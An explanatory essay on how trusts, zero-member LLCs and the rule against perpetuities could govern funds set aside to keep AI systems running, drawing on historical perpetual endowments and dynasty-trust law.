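# Perpetual trusts, zero-member companies and the rule against perpetuities for AI resources

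## How property can be held without a human owner

If a person gives away $10 million to keep an AI system running for ever, the system cannot own the money, because no legal system at present treats software as an owner. The money therefore needs a vehicle, an arrangement in which somebody or something that the law does recognise, such as a bank or a company, holds the money and spends it on the system. Most of the available vehicles are trusts or companies. People developed both mainly to pass on family wealth and do business, but some versions can apparently run with no human owner or beneficiary. One old limit on such arrangements is the rule against perpetuities, which English judges developed from the seventeenth century onward to stop people from controlling property for too long after their deaths. Whether that rule, or a new one like it, could cap what AI systems hold depends on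 exactly what it restricts.

Someone might set up such a fund out of attachment. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) raises the prospect of people who want to leave an inheritance to a companion robot. Someone might also set one up for the system's own sake. The argument is that if digital minds can have interests, they need computing power and maintenance roughly as people need food and shelter, and would have some claim to both. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, discuss future systems that might hold something like a right to continued existence, but take no side on whether anyone should build them. They think the law could still require an off-switch, preferably a reversible pause that keeps the system's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in storage. Someone would have to pay for that storage. Hoel and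 Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, worry instead that almost any rights for AI, including allowing companies with only machines in them, would lead step by step to people losing power. Applied to property, this is the fear of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of the economy as AI systems come to own or direct more of it.

### Legal persons, and why an AI system is not one

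A legal person is anything the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings and companies are both legal persons. According to Alexander and colleagues, the law recognises human persons, who exist regardless of statute, but it creates companies, which a legislature or court can dissolve. Hoel and Aguirre note that the idea of a person created by law is traditionally credited to Pope Innocent IV, whose commentary of 1250 accounted for the rights of monasteries while insisting that a body without a soul could not have the same rights as a human being.

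AI systems fall under neither heading. Alexander and colleagues found that everywhere lawmakers or courts had ruled on the matter, they had classed AI systems as objects, like cars and dogs. If a dog bites someone, the victim sues the owner. If a chatbot does harm, the parties argue in court over whether the company or the user is liable, and nobody proposes collecting damages from the chatbot.

The best-known American case came out of copyright law. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture and named his software, the "Creativity Machine", as its author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Under the Copyright Act an author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, so an author would normally have to be capable of owning something. The judges wrote that "Machines do not have property,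 traditional human lifespans, family members" or several other things authors are assumed to have under the Act. But this was one item in a long argument about the wording of one statute, and the same judges noted that married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even when the law barred them from owning the copyright. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, without comment (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The ruling therefore stands, and it is good evidence of what American judges assume about machines and property, but rather weak authority on ownership in general.

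Legislatures could change the legal position. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four US states that have moved to prohibit AI personhood. In Argentina, Javier Milei's government wants to allow "non-human corporations", but ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) still described the plan as a bill in late September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reported that the bill required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability.

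People can still create a legal person that exists for the sake of an AI system. Alexander and colleagues compare this to the rivers that some countries have given legal personality. Strictly, the legal person there is an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river, not the river itself. In the same way, a company's whole business could be maintaining one AI system. The company would own the $10 million, and the system would remain an object, quite possibly one of the company's own assets.

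A separate legal person also changes who pays when something goes wrong. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats AI personhood as a grant of separate assets and limited liability, which means that people with claims against the entity can normally reach only those assets. Zucca argues that because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, an owner can spread one activity over many of them with very little money in each, which makes a minimum capital requirement for each entity ineffective. A ceiling on what each entity may own could be avoided in much the same way.

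### Trusts

In a trust, a person called the settlor transfers property to a trustee, who holds it for the benefit of other people, called beneficiaries, or for a purpose. The trustee, often a bank or a trust company, becomes the property's legal owner and can invest it, sell it and sign contracts over it, but must use it as the terms of the trust direct. Beneficiaries can sue a trustee who misuses the property.

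The beneficiary principle is the rule that a private trust needs someone for whose benefit a court can enforce it. *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (Crawford, 2026) argues that the principle was always an enforcement device, meant to ensure that someone with a legal claim was watching the trustee. On that view, a trust with no beneficiary is a problem because nobody has standing to complain if the trustee departs from the trust's terms, and the solution is to give someone else the power to enforce them.

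Many US states have put these rules into statutes based on a model law, the Uniform Trust Code. In Maine's version, a beneficiary is a "person" with a present or future interest in the trust. The Maine Legislature's *§103. Definitions* lists what counts as a person, including individuals, corporations, partnerships, governments and "any other legal or commercial entity". The list does not mention AI systems, but it does include limited liability companies, so a planner could make a company set up to run an AI system the beneficiary of a trust.

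So if the settlor of the $10 million writes "in trust for my AI system", an ordinary private trust fails because it has no beneficiary, and the money normally goes back to the settlor or the settlor's estate. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 402. Requirements for creation* calls for a definite beneficiary unless the trust is charitable, provides for the care of an animal, or serves a noncharitable purpose. The last kind, called a purpose trust, carries out a purpose and has no person as beneficiary. Crawford thinks current law most likely already permits such trusts for the perpetual maintenance of AI companions. Section 402 also bars one person from being both the sole trustee and the sole beneficiary, so a company that ran the AI system could not hold the fund in trust for itself alone.

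### Limited liability companies

A limited liability company, or LLC, is a legal person, so it can own the $10 million without a trustee. Its owners are called members. It may also have a manager, who runs it day to day and need not be a member. Its rules come mainly from its operating agreement, a private contract that sets out who decides what, who gets paid, and how the rules can change.

American law places few limits on an LLC's operating agreement. Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* describes the LLC as an entity that its organisers can structure however they like, with control held by a single person or by something as elaborate as the US government. An operating agreement can also attach legal consequences to the output of a computer program. Businesses already do this in a small way when software calculates each owner's share using a formula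 that no human follows in detail, and the agreement makes the result binding. In principle, an agreement could also give software some control over spending.

An LLC that holds money for an AI system ordinarily still has a human owner. If a founder forms an LLC, puts in $10 million and writes an agreement that dedicates the money to the system, the founder is the LLC's only member and can later amend the agreement and take the money back. The LLC stops having a human owner only if its last member leaves and the company continues without any members. Bayern calls the result a zero-member LLC and argues that several American statutes allow it.

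### The rule against perpetuities

Trust lawyers divide property into interests, which are rights to have something now or later. A future interest is contingent while a condition remains unmet, such as a child reaching a certain age. It vests once the conditions are met and the holder is known, even if the holder has to wait for the money. The common-law rule against perpetuities voids a contingent interest unless it is certain, on the day the settlor creates it, to vest or fail within 21 years after the death of someone alive on that day. That person is called the measuring life. Waggoner (2014), in *Congress Promotes Perpetual Trusts*, traces the usual one-sentence statement of the rule to John Chipman Gray, a Harvard law professor of the late nineteenth century.

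A family trust illustrates the arithmetic. Anna is thirty and has no children. A settlor dies and leaves a fund in trust to pay the income to Anna for life, and then the capital to those of her children who reach 21. The gift is valid because Anna is the measuring life, and any child she leaves will either turn 21 or die within 21 years of her death (the law allows a few extra months for a pregnancy).

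If the age were 25 instead of 21, the gift would fail. Anna might have a child and die when that child is two. The child would turn 25 about 23 years after Anna's death, two years too late, and cannot serve as a measuring life because the child did not exist when the settlor made the gift. Dukeminier and Krier's *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* uses nearly this case and adds that if one child's share might vest too late, the gift to all the children is void, even for those who would have qualified in time.

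Under the rule against perpetuities, a gift can fail because of something that might happen, however unlikely. In another of Dukeminier and Krier's examples, a sensible gift to grandchildren fails because the law conclusively presumes that a seventy-year-old may have another child.

According to Dukeminier and Krier, the judges who developed the perpetuities period had in mind a landowner who feared leaving the family estate to an incompetent son. A father could judge the relatives he knew but knew nothing about the unborn, so the courts let his judgment bind the property during the lives of the relatives he knew. The judges later added time for the next generation to grow up, and after about 150 years the period had settled at lives in being plus 21 years. Copyright terms are also usually based on a human life, running for the author's life plus seventy years. In Thaler's case, the D.C.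 Circuit observed that machines do not have "lives" to count by.

A valid purpose trust might direct the trustee to pay for running an AI system and, when the system shuts down, to give whatever remains to the settlor's descendants then living. Because the shutdown might not come for 300 years, the descendants' interest is void from the start under the common-law rule against perpetuities, even if everybody expects the system to be obsolete within five years.

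In that example, the rule invalidates the descendants' claim but doesn't limit the size of the fund, which could be $10,000 or $10 billion. The rule also doesn't set a date by which a trust must end. Waggoner counts this among the rule's flaws, since it tests only whether contingent interests are valid. A settlor could give a fund's income to an existing company for 500 years and then its capital to Anna or her estate. This would satisfy the rule on the first day, because both recipients are known and no condition remains to be met. If an LLC owns its money outright, there is no future interest for the rule to test. Crawford, who wants tighter limits on purpose trusts, proposes separate limits on how long they can last and on the resources they can tie up, which seems right.

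At least seventeen American jurisdictions had already abolished the rule against perpetuities for perpetual or near-perpetual trusts when Dukeminier and Krier wrote in 2003.

### Four questions to ask of any vehicle

Trusts, companies and bare software differ so much in form that their labels are a poor guide to what they do. Asking the same four questions about each makes them easier to compare.

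1. Who controls the assets? In a trust it is the trustee, and in an LLC the members or a manager. Formal control can be hollow, though, if the terms oblige that person to do whatever a program's output dictates.

2. Who can enforce the limits? A family trust has beneficiaries who can sue, and an LLC has members. Take them away and the answer may be nobody. Bayern imagines a homeowner who sells a house to an LLC under software control, and doubts that she could undo the sale merely because the idea of such a buyer offends her.

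3. Who is the residual claimant, meaning whoever is entitled to what remains after debts and expenses are paid? Such a person has a motive to watch the spending, and often a motive to wind the whole thing up. A vehicle without one can go on reinvesting with nobody waiting for the money.

4. When must it end? An LLC can last indefinitely unless its agreement, its members or a statute end it. A trust runs for as long as its terms provide, within whatever limits local law sets. The common-law rule against perpetuities presses on that choice only indirectly: a settlor who wants the capital to reach descendants not yet born has to let it vest in time.

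## The Thellusson will and what long accumulation does to a fund

Accumulation means adding a fund's income to its capital instead of paying it out, so that the fund earns a little more each year. The rule against perpetuities did little to stop it, as the English public learned in 1797, when the merchant banker Peter Thellusson died and left most of his fortune to descendants who had not yet been born.

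### Thellusson's nine lives

Thellusson came from a Swiss banking family, moved to England in 1760 with £12,000, and died with about £800,000. Legacies to his widow and children left about £600,000, more than the £500,000 the government had borrowed from the Bank of England in 1790. Thellusson told his trustees to accumulate the income on the £600,000 and buy land with it. A discussion paper by the Scottish Law Commission, the public body that reviews Scots law, tells the story in detail.

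The accumulation was to continue until the last of Thellusson's sons, grandsons and later male descendants who were alive or in the womb at his death had died. There were nine such people: three sons and six grandsons, two of them unborn twins. The fund would then split into three, with one share for the eldest male-line descendant of each son. If there were no such descendants, the money would go toward the national debt. None of the nine could inherit any of the fund, because the will used their lives only to set how long the accumulation lasted.

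According to a forecast in the report of the first lawsuit, the fund would exceed £19 million if the last of the nine lived another seventy years and the fund earned 5%. *Winged Riches*, a *Times* article that a New Zealand newspaper reprinted in 1859, cites earlier estimates as high as £32 million.

The family sued within nine months and lost. In 1799 Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, called the will "so unkind and so illiberal" but found no rule that it broke. A settlor may name several measuring lives, provided they have all begun when the gift takes effect, and Thellusson's gift would vest as soon as the last of them ended. He had not used the extra 21 years the rule allows. When the case, *Thellusson v Woodford*, reached the House of Lords in 1805, Lord Eldon reasoned that a person who may keep property from vesting for a certain period may also let the income accumulate for that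 period.

Loughborough had meanwhile taken the matter to Parliament, where Lord Hawkesbury warned of "too great a mass of property" in one person's hands, to the danger of the state. The Accumulations Act 1800 passed by 50 votes to 3. It allowed accumulation for only one of four periods:

- the settlor's own life
- 21 years from the settlor's death
- the childhood of anyone alive or in the womb at the settlor's death
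- the childhood of anyone who would be entitled to the income if of full age

If a will directed accumulation for longer than the Act allowed, the income from the extra years went to whoever would have received it without that direction. The Act did not limit the size of the fund, so a fund of any amount could still accumulate for 21 years after a death. At 5% a year, a fund grows to about 2.8 times its original size in 21 years and about 30 times in 70 years.

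Parliament did not apply the Act to Thellusson's own will, which ran until the last of the nine died in February 1856. His descendants then went back to court over whether "eldest" meant the senior branch of the family or the oldest man. The Times expected the estate to be split into two shares instead of three. One heir, Charles Sabine Thellusson, inherited the 8,000-acre Brodsworth estate in Yorkshire in 1858, according to English Heritage's *The Decline of the Country House at Brodsworth Hall*. The whole fund came to little more than half a million pounds, less than Thellusson had left.

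Legal costs were too small to explain the fund's shortfall, though they are usually blamed for it. The litigation lasted about sixty years, produced more than 950 court orders, and cost around £150,000. At 5%, £600,000 grows to about £10.7 million in 59 years. Even if the family had paid the entire £150,000 on the first day, the fund would have ended up only £2.7 million smaller.

The forecasters also seem to have assumed too high a return. Lord Brougham, a later Lord Chancellor, said in 1831 that the estate had brought in nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died, or about 3.3% of £600,000. Reinvesting everything at that rate would have produced roughly £4 million by 1856. Brougham added that the income had risen to only a little over £22,000 after 33 years, although steady reinvestment should have almost tripled it. The Times blamed the Court of Chancery, which supervised the estate, and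 joked that you could recognise a Chancery property by its missing windows and peeling paint.

### Franklin's two cities and Holdeen's thousand years

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, had already tried the same thing on a much smaller scale. He left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend to young married tradesmen at 5% interest. According to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, he expected each gift to grow to £131,000 in a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and leave the rest to grow for another hundred years to £4,061,000, which the city and its state would divide.

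Boston's fund reached $391,000 after the first century, while Philadelphia's stood at $172,350 in 1907, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*. From a starting sum of £1,000, worth about $4,444 in 1790, those figures imply growth of about 4.6% a year in Boston and 3.2% in Philadelphia. The apprenticeship system that was supposed to supply borrowers had died out, and Boston stopped making the loans and bought shares.

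By 1990 Boston had about $4.5 million and Philadelphia about $2 million. Billy Penn (2023) attributes the difference to management. *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990) gives $520,000 for Philadelphia, but that was only the city's share, and the rest went to Pennsylvania. Franklin's forecast of £4,061,000 would have been about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day.

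Boston's fund was also often in court. Franklin's heirs sued for it in 1891 and lost. In 1903 the state's highest court ruled that the city's aldermen, who had been helping to manage the money, had no power over it. In 1958 the legislature passed an act to give the fund to a technical institute some thirty years early. The fund was then worth about $1.58 million, according to Wilkins (1960), in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General*. The attempt evidently failed, since the fund still existed in 1990. After the 200 years were up, the managers had to ask the court who should get the money, and the court decided the question in Greaney (1993), in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General*.

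Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, was more ambitious. He believed that governments could one day live off endowments instead of taxes. In *Estate of Holdeen v. Commissioner* (1975), the U.S. Tax Court counted some 186 trust agreements that he had made. The roughly fifty at issue in the case were to last 500 or 1,000 years, after which Pennsylvania would receive everything. In one trust from 1945, the Unitarian church received 1/500 of the income in the first year, 2/500 in the second and so on, and the trustees were to accumulate the rest until 2444.

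The Pennsylvania Supreme Court stopped this in *Trust of Holdeen* (Roberts, 1979). Holdeen had put "comparatively modest sums" into the five trusts at issue, and by one estimate they had grown to more than $12 million, though the record did not show the exact amounts he put in. In an earlier case, the court had struck down a 400-year accumulation because a charitable trust may accumulate income only to a reasonable extent. It now held that Holdeen's accumulation clauses had been void from the day he wrote them. The accumulated income went to the Unitarians because Holdeen had named them as the fallback.

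The court ended the compounding but let the trusts continue, and the church became entitled to all their future income. The ruling shows that the law can limit accumulation and duration separately. The opinion also cited a draft restatement of American property law under which the reasonableness test covers only charities. For other trusts, the draft applied the rule against perpetuities to accumulation. A private trust to keep an AI system running would probably fall into the second group, and many states have since loosened or repealed the rule.

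### How a fund's share of the economy grows

In 1961 the *New York Times* warned that another of Holdeen's trusts, due to mature in 2936, "could ultimately shatter the nation's financial structure." *The magic of compound interest?* (2011), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the warning and points out that it leaves out economic growth. Because the economy grows too, a fund can become enormous in dollars and remain a small part of the economy.

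Suppose a fund starts at F and grows at a rate r each year, while the total wealth in the economy starts at W and grows at g. After t years the fund is worth F × (1 + r)^t and the economy's wealth is W × (1 + g)^t. Dividing one by the other gives the fund's share, s:

s(t) = s(0) × [(1 + r) / (1 + g)]^t

Both rates must include inflation or both must leave it out. If r is 5% and g is 2%, the share grows by a factor of 1.05/1.02, or about 1.0294, each year. It doubles in about 24 years and grows a thousandfold in about 238.

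A fund's share of an economy's wealth can grow a thousandfold and still be small. In an economy with $100 trillion of wealth, a round number for illustration, a $10 million fund starts with one ten-millionth of the total and owns one ten-thousandth after 238 years. It would need almost 400 years to reach 1%. A $1 trillion fund would start at 1% and reach 10% in about 79 years. Over the next century or so, the starting size matters far more than the length of the trust.

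The formula assumes that the fund spends nothing, pays no tax and stays small. A fund that owned a tenth of everything would start to change both rates. Competing with other investors for assets would push down r, and the fund's own growth would be a noticeable part of g. The formula would also eventually put the fund's share above 100%, which is impossible.

Spending and tax make a difference from the first year. The table keeps g at 2% and lowers the return that the fund keeps.

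| What the fund pays out of a 5% return | Growth it keeps | Share doubles in | Share grows a thousandfold in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 24 years | 238 years |
| Tax on a quarter of the return | 3.75% | 41 years | 406 years |
| The same tax, plus fees of 1% of the fund | 2.75% | 95 years | 943 years |
| No tax or fees, but 3% of the fund spent each year | 2% | never | never |

In the table, "tax on a quarter of the return" means that tax takes a quarter of the return. The last row matters most for an AI system's upkeep. A $10 million fund that earned $500,000 and spent $300,000 on running the system would grow only as fast as the economy.

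Philadelphia's Franklin fund did worse. After the city paid out most of the fund in 1907, about $39,000 remained, and by 1990 this had grown about fiftyfold, to $2 million. The American economy, measured in dollars, grew well over a hundredfold in the same years, so the fund's share of it shrank by more than half.

### Which of these losses an AI-managed fund would escape

The most likely gain from an AI manager is better investment. BenefitsPRO (2017) reports that Boston's Franklin fund grew 75% in the 1950s, while the Schoellkopf Fund, a private fund with no major limits on its investments, grew 285%. That comparison covers only one decade and one other fund, so it is weak evidence of how much restrictions usually reduce growth. Still, an AI manager with broad powers would presumably stop reserving money for apprentice loans once there were no apprentices to borrow it. It might also charge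 less than human managers, although running it costs money and a human trustee would still want a fee. Beating the market would be harder, because investors as a group earn the market return before costs, and an AI manager would have no advantage if everyone else had an equally good one.

Tax would be harder to avoid. Holdeen and his heirs fought the federal tax authority from the 1940s to the 1970s. In *Holdeen v. Ratterree*, the authority had taxed him on the income from five trusts, arguing that the long accumulations made them void and that he still controlled the assets. His side eventually won in the Tax Court, but those trusts had charities as beneficiaries. A fund that maintains one AI system probably could not claim to be a charity, and good planning would only reduce its tax bill.

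Whether an accumulation is challenged depends largely on who stands to gain by suing. Thellusson's children wanted the money he had kept from them. The Unitarians went along with Holdeen's plan while he was alive and went to court after he died. Pennsylvania asked the court to strike down the accumulation clauses only for the future. The court refused, and attributed the long delay to the failure of any interested party to bring the matter before it. A fund with no beneficiary might have no interested party once the founder's relatives had lost or given up. That would save the fund legal fees, but it might also let an unlawful accumulation run for centuries.

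Even a capable manager cannot prevent a legislature from changing the law. Parliament passed the Accumulations Act three years after Thellusson's death, when his fund had hardly begun to grow, because a forecast of its future size was alarming. Governments and conquerors have also seized endowments. The online discussion *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* considers the economist Philip Trammell's argument about waqfs, Islamic charitable endowments, many of which were meant to last forever. Trammell argues that one wave of seizures can close many waqfs at once, so a long list of failures may reflect only a few events. His critic replies that most charities fail even before their planned end dates, and that no legal structure fixes this.

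The critic seems to be right about a single fund. Trammell's own illustration uses a 0.5% chance of seizure each year, which gives a fund a 0.7% chance of surviving a thousand years. At the same rate, a fund would have about a 30% chance of lasting the 238 years it needs to multiply its share by a thousand.

### Computing power does not compound by itself

So far we have assumed that the fund holds capital, such as shares or land, which can earn a return for a very long time. Thellusson's land was still there in 1856, despite Chancery's poor management. But an AI system needs computing power, or compute, and the chips that supply it wear out or become obsolete within years.

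Suppose a fund spends its whole $10 million on chips that last five years. If it only runs its AI system on them, it will be left with only old hardware. To maintain its value, it must earn about $2 million a year from the chips, after paying for electricity and premises, and save that for replacements. To grow by 5% a year as well, it must earn about $2.5 million a year. The chips can earn this if the fund rents them out or the system does paid work, but then the growth comes from the business and depends on customers.

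A fund's share of the world's compute can also fall while all its chips still work. If the world's total compute doubled every year, a fund that began with 1% of it and bought nothing more would have about 0.03% after five years. Here, g in the share formula is the growth rate of the world's compute, which can be much higher than that of its wealth. Newer chips tend to do more work per dollar, so a fund that wants compute in ten years would usually do better to hold shares now and buy the chips later.

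A fund may never need to buy chips, because it can rent computing power by the hour from a cloud company. A limit on the chips it owns would therefore not limit the compute it uses. A limit on its capital eventually would, because the fund has to pay the rent. If it did buy its own hardware, keeping one system running for 300 years on machines that last five would mean buying the machines sixty times.

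## Dynasty trusts and the repeal of the rule against perpetuities

A dynasty trust is a trust meant to last for many generations or forever, usually for one family. Thellusson could tie up his fortune only until the last of nine living people died, but a settlor in South Dakota today can do so for as long as there are descendants to pay. Since the 1980s, most American states have also relaxed or abolished their limits on how long a trust can last, largely because of a federal tax meant to discourage long family trusts.

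### The tax that made perpetual trusts worth having

American estate tax falls on property that a person can pass on at death. Before 1986, a rich settlor could leave a fund in trust that paid its income to her daughter for life, then to her grandson for life, and then passed the capital to her great-grandchildren. Her own estate might owe tax at the start, but the deaths of the daughter and grandson triggered no tax because their rights to the income ended when they died.

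Congress tried to close this gap in 1986 with the generation-skipping transfer tax, which applies the top estate tax rate when property passes to someone two or more generations below the settlor. Each settlor received an exemption, originally $1 million. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005) explain in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* that a trust funded within the exemption stays free of the tax for as long as it lasts, however much it grows. Congress set no time limit itself and relied on state perpetuities law to supply one.

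Sitkoff and Schanzenbach cite an estate planner's calculation of what exemption from the generation-skipping tax is worth. If $1 million grows at 5% a year after income tax, it becomes $131.5 million in a century. If the generation-skipping tax takes 47%, the top rate in 2005, every 25 years, only $10.4 million remains. At today's 40% rate, about $17 million would remain. The exemption has risen to $15 million per person for 2026, according to Chambers' *Private Wealth 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. On the same assumptions, an exempt trust of that size would be worth almost $2 billion after a century.

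The rule against perpetuities limited family trusts in practice, although it sets no end date for a trust. By the end of the perpetuities period, everyone with a claim to the property is known, and together they can end the trust even if the settlor forbade it. A lawyer could extend the period to about a century by naming a dozen healthy babies as measuring lives. A settlor who wanted to keep a trust exempt for longer needed a state without the rule.

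Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota had already abolished the rule against perpetuities, in 1957, 1969 and 1983, for reasons unrelated to the new tax. Delaware followed in 1995. The official summary of its bill stated that these states had "a competitive advantage over Delaware in attracting assets held in trusts". A settlor who lives elsewhere can use Delaware's law by appointing a Delaware bank as trustee and giving it custody of the fund, and the bank earns the fees.

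Eight more states allowed perpetual trusts between 1997 and 2000. The New Jersey bill's stated purpose was to let the state's banks offer dynasty trusts like those available elsewhere. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach found little or no debate in the state legislatures about whether the rule against perpetuities had merit.

Repealing the rule against perpetuities probably also lets trusts accumulate income for longer. The common law sets the same limit for the perpetuities period and the accumulation period, so Sitkoff and Schanzenbach reason that a state that extends one extends the other. Delaware, Illinois and South Dakota address accumulation by statute. Thellusson measured his accumulation period by nine lives, but someone creating a trust in one of those states today apparently would not need to.

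### How much money moved

Sitkoff and Schanzenbach used the annual reports that banks and other trustees file with federal regulators, which give total trust assets and the number of accounts in each state. They compared changes in trust assets from 1985 to 2003 between states that abolished the rule and states that kept it. This method, called differences-in-differences, controls for fixed differences between states and for anything that affected all states in the same year, such as a rise in the stock market.

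Abolishing the rule against perpetuities raised a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion on average, or 20%, and its average account size by about $200,000. Across the seventeen states that had abolished the rule, the estimated increase in trust assets totals roughly $100 billion, about a tenth of all trust assets reported in 2003. This total is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of $11 billion to $200 billion. The data also don't distinguish new trusts from existing ones that moved, and they exclude trustees who don't report to federal regulators.

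The most persuasive finding is that abolishing the rule brought measurable new trust business only to states that did not tax the income of trusts from out of state. This is what one would expect if settlors were looking for the lowest tax bill. It also means that these states collected little tax from the new business, and the gains went to banks and lawyers.

There is little sign that people wanted perpetual trusts for their own sake. In 1985, before the tax, Idaho, South Dakota and Wisconsin already allowed trusts to last forever but had attracted no obvious influx of money. The average trust account was worth $224,000 in Idaho, $228,000 in South Dakota and $257,000 in Wisconsin, compared with $393,000 nationally. Someone who wants to maintain an AI system for centuries would be an unusual customer, because they would want a perpetual trust specifically for its duration.

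The market has grown a lot since 2003. Using figures from the Institute for Policy Studies' *Billionaire Enabler States* (2022), Nonprofit Quarterly reported in late 2022 that American trusts and estates held $5.6 trillion in 2021, up from $678 billion in 1990. South Dakota accounted for $512 billion, about eight times the state's annual economic output. These figures cover all kinds of trusts. Private trusts make no public filings, so nobody knows for sure how much of the money is in perpetual ones.

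### Perpetuity periods now in force

Nonprofit Quarterly lists fourteen states that allow perpetual trusts, two of them with limits on land. Another twelve allow trusts to last roughly 300 years or more, and nine let the settlor opt out of the rule against perpetuities. Minnesota has since brought the total to thirty-six. Mercer Advisors' *What changed with Minnesota's dynasty trust law in 2025?* reports that the state extended its limit from 90 years to 500 in May 2025. The total may be off by a state or two because sources classify some states differently. For instance, Nonprofit Quarterly listed Arkansas as perpetual, while Chambers gives it a 365-year period dating from 2023.

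The table gives examples, mostly from a list by the estate-planning company Trust & Will.

| Place | Longest period |
|---|---|
| Alaska, New Hampshire, New Jersey, South Dakota | No limit |
| Delaware | No limit, but 110 years for land |
| Florida, Wyoming | 1,000 years |
| Minnesota | 500 years |
| Arkansas, Nevada | 365 years |
| Tennessee | 360 years |
| Texas | 300 years |
| England and Wales | 125 years |
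| States that keep the uniform rule | 90 years |

The 90-year figure comes from the Uniform Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities, a 1986 model law drafted mainly by Waggoner. Under it, an interest is valid if it satisfies the common-law rule or actually vests within 90 years. If it does neither, a court rewrites the gift to come as close as possible to what the settlor wanted. The gift to Anna's children at 25, which the common-law rule would void from the start, would almost certainly survive.

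Waggoner's committee chose 90 years because it approximates what lives in being plus 21 years would usually produce, and because a fixed number of years is easier to track than the lives of a list of people. Dukeminier and Krier think this did lasting damage. The reason for the old period was that a settlor could judge the relatives he knew. That reason isn't apparent from a number alone, so legislators who see 90 years in a statute may not see why it shouldn't be 150 or 1,000.

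England has kept a limit on the perpetuity period, which an Act of 2009 set at 125 years. According to Dukeminier and Krier, the English Law Commission recommended that figure because it was probably the longest period a settlor could already get by using a monarch's living descendants as measuring lives.

Some American states may not have had the power to repeal the rule. Horowitz and Sitkoff, in *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts*, found that nine state constitutions forbid "perpetuities", and that five of those states nevertheless allow perpetual trusts by statute. They argue that the bans were aimed at the entail, an old form of ownership that kept land in one family by passing it to an heir in each generation. A perpetual trust likewise keeps shares and bonds in one family, so they think the bans cover it. They also conclude that a court in a state with such a ban is not permitted to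 give effect to a perpetual trust from another state.

The Arkansas constitution declares perpetuities "contrary to the genius of a republic", but Chambers reports that no appellate court has yet decided whether the state's 365-year perpetuities period violates that provision. Families who want a truly perpetual trust often choose another state to be safe.

Congress could remove most of the incentive by limiting how long the tax exemption lasts. The Treasury proposed a fix in its budget plans for 2015, but Waggoner thought it much too weak, and the House tax-writing committee ignored it. The Institute for Policy Studies wants a public register of trusts and a federal rule against perpetuities that would override state law. Congress has since made the exemption larger, and advisers still promote Minnesota's 500-year trusts to reduce the tax.

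### Harms, and a defence

Much of the criticism concerns what happens to a family trust as it ages. Waggoner projected that an average trust would have about 114,500 living beneficiaries after 350 years. By then, the settlor's descendants would be nearly strangers to the settlor and to one another. Even a great-great-grandchild shares only about 6% of the settlor's genes. Waggoner also expects management costs to rise and the trust's terms to become obsolete. Dukeminier and Krier also question how later generations can control trustees they did not choose.

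In *Anti Trusts*, Kades objects to the flexibility of trusts in general. Companies have owners, and charities have purposes that the law approves, but a private trust can divide property among any people, over any period and on any conditions. Kades argues that lawyers have used this freedom more to avoid taxes and defeat creditors than to do anything useful. Kades would replace most private trusts with a narrower "Restricted Donative Trust".

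In *A Defense of Perpetual Trusts*, an essay in the ACTEC Law Journal, Fein (2022) accepts that family dynasty trusts exploit a tax loophole and calls them unsavoury. But Fein thinks critics have ignored every other kind of perpetual trust. Private foundations and stewardship trusts need to last indefinitely, and each had to get an exemption from a legislature. Now that anyone can create a perpetual trust, Fein expects people to invent new kinds that benefit society.

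Kades and Fein therefore disagree about what lawyers will do once perpetual trusts are generally allowed. The evidence so far favours Kades, since tax seems to explain nearly all the demand. Fein's examples also show that useful perpetual trusts could exist under the old rule if their supporters first persuaded a legislature to allow them. A trust for an AI system is the sort of novel use Fein has in mind, and under general repeal nobody has to make the case for it in advance.

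The practical objections to a perpetual trust are weaker when its only beneficiary is an AI system. The number of beneficiaries does not grow to 114,500, and the settlor presumably doesn't care how closely the system is related to anyone. The remaining worry is that nobody living can redirect a large fund.

### Why repeal is not enough for an AI system

Repeal lifted the time limit on private trusts but left the beneficiary principle in place. A dynasty trust still needs beneficiaries who are legal persons, and an AI system isn't one. If a founder names her descendants as beneficiaries and tells the trustee to spend the income on the system, the descendants have good reason to object, because spending on computing reduces what they receive. A trust with no beneficiary depends on separate rules about purpose trusts.

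Repeal does help with gifts that take effect when an AI system shuts down. At common law, a gift of the fund to the settlor's descendants who are alive at that time is void. In South Dakota it should now be valid, at least if the trustee is free to sell the trust's assets in the meantime.

An AI system can also have a role in an ordinary dynasty trust without owning or receiving anything, by helping to run it.

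### Settlor-trained AI

*Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (Murphy, 2025) describes a proposal by Murphy and David Hirsch, American trusts lawyers at McGuireWoods. The founder of a trust would train a model on her emails, texts, journals and answers to hypothetical questions. After her death, the trustees could ask the model what she would have wanted, or the trust could require them to follow the model's answers. According to McGuireWoods, companies have been selling AI imitations of dead people for some time.

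Murphy gives two cases where a model trained on the settlor might have helped. Beryl Buck left a fortune to the needy of one California county, and when its value soared, the trustees wanted to spend some of it in other counties. Joseph Pulitzer told his family to keep his newspaper, *The World*, which began to lose money after his death. In both cases trustees and judges had to guess what the dead person would have said. The model's answer would also be a guess, though perhaps one based on better evidence.

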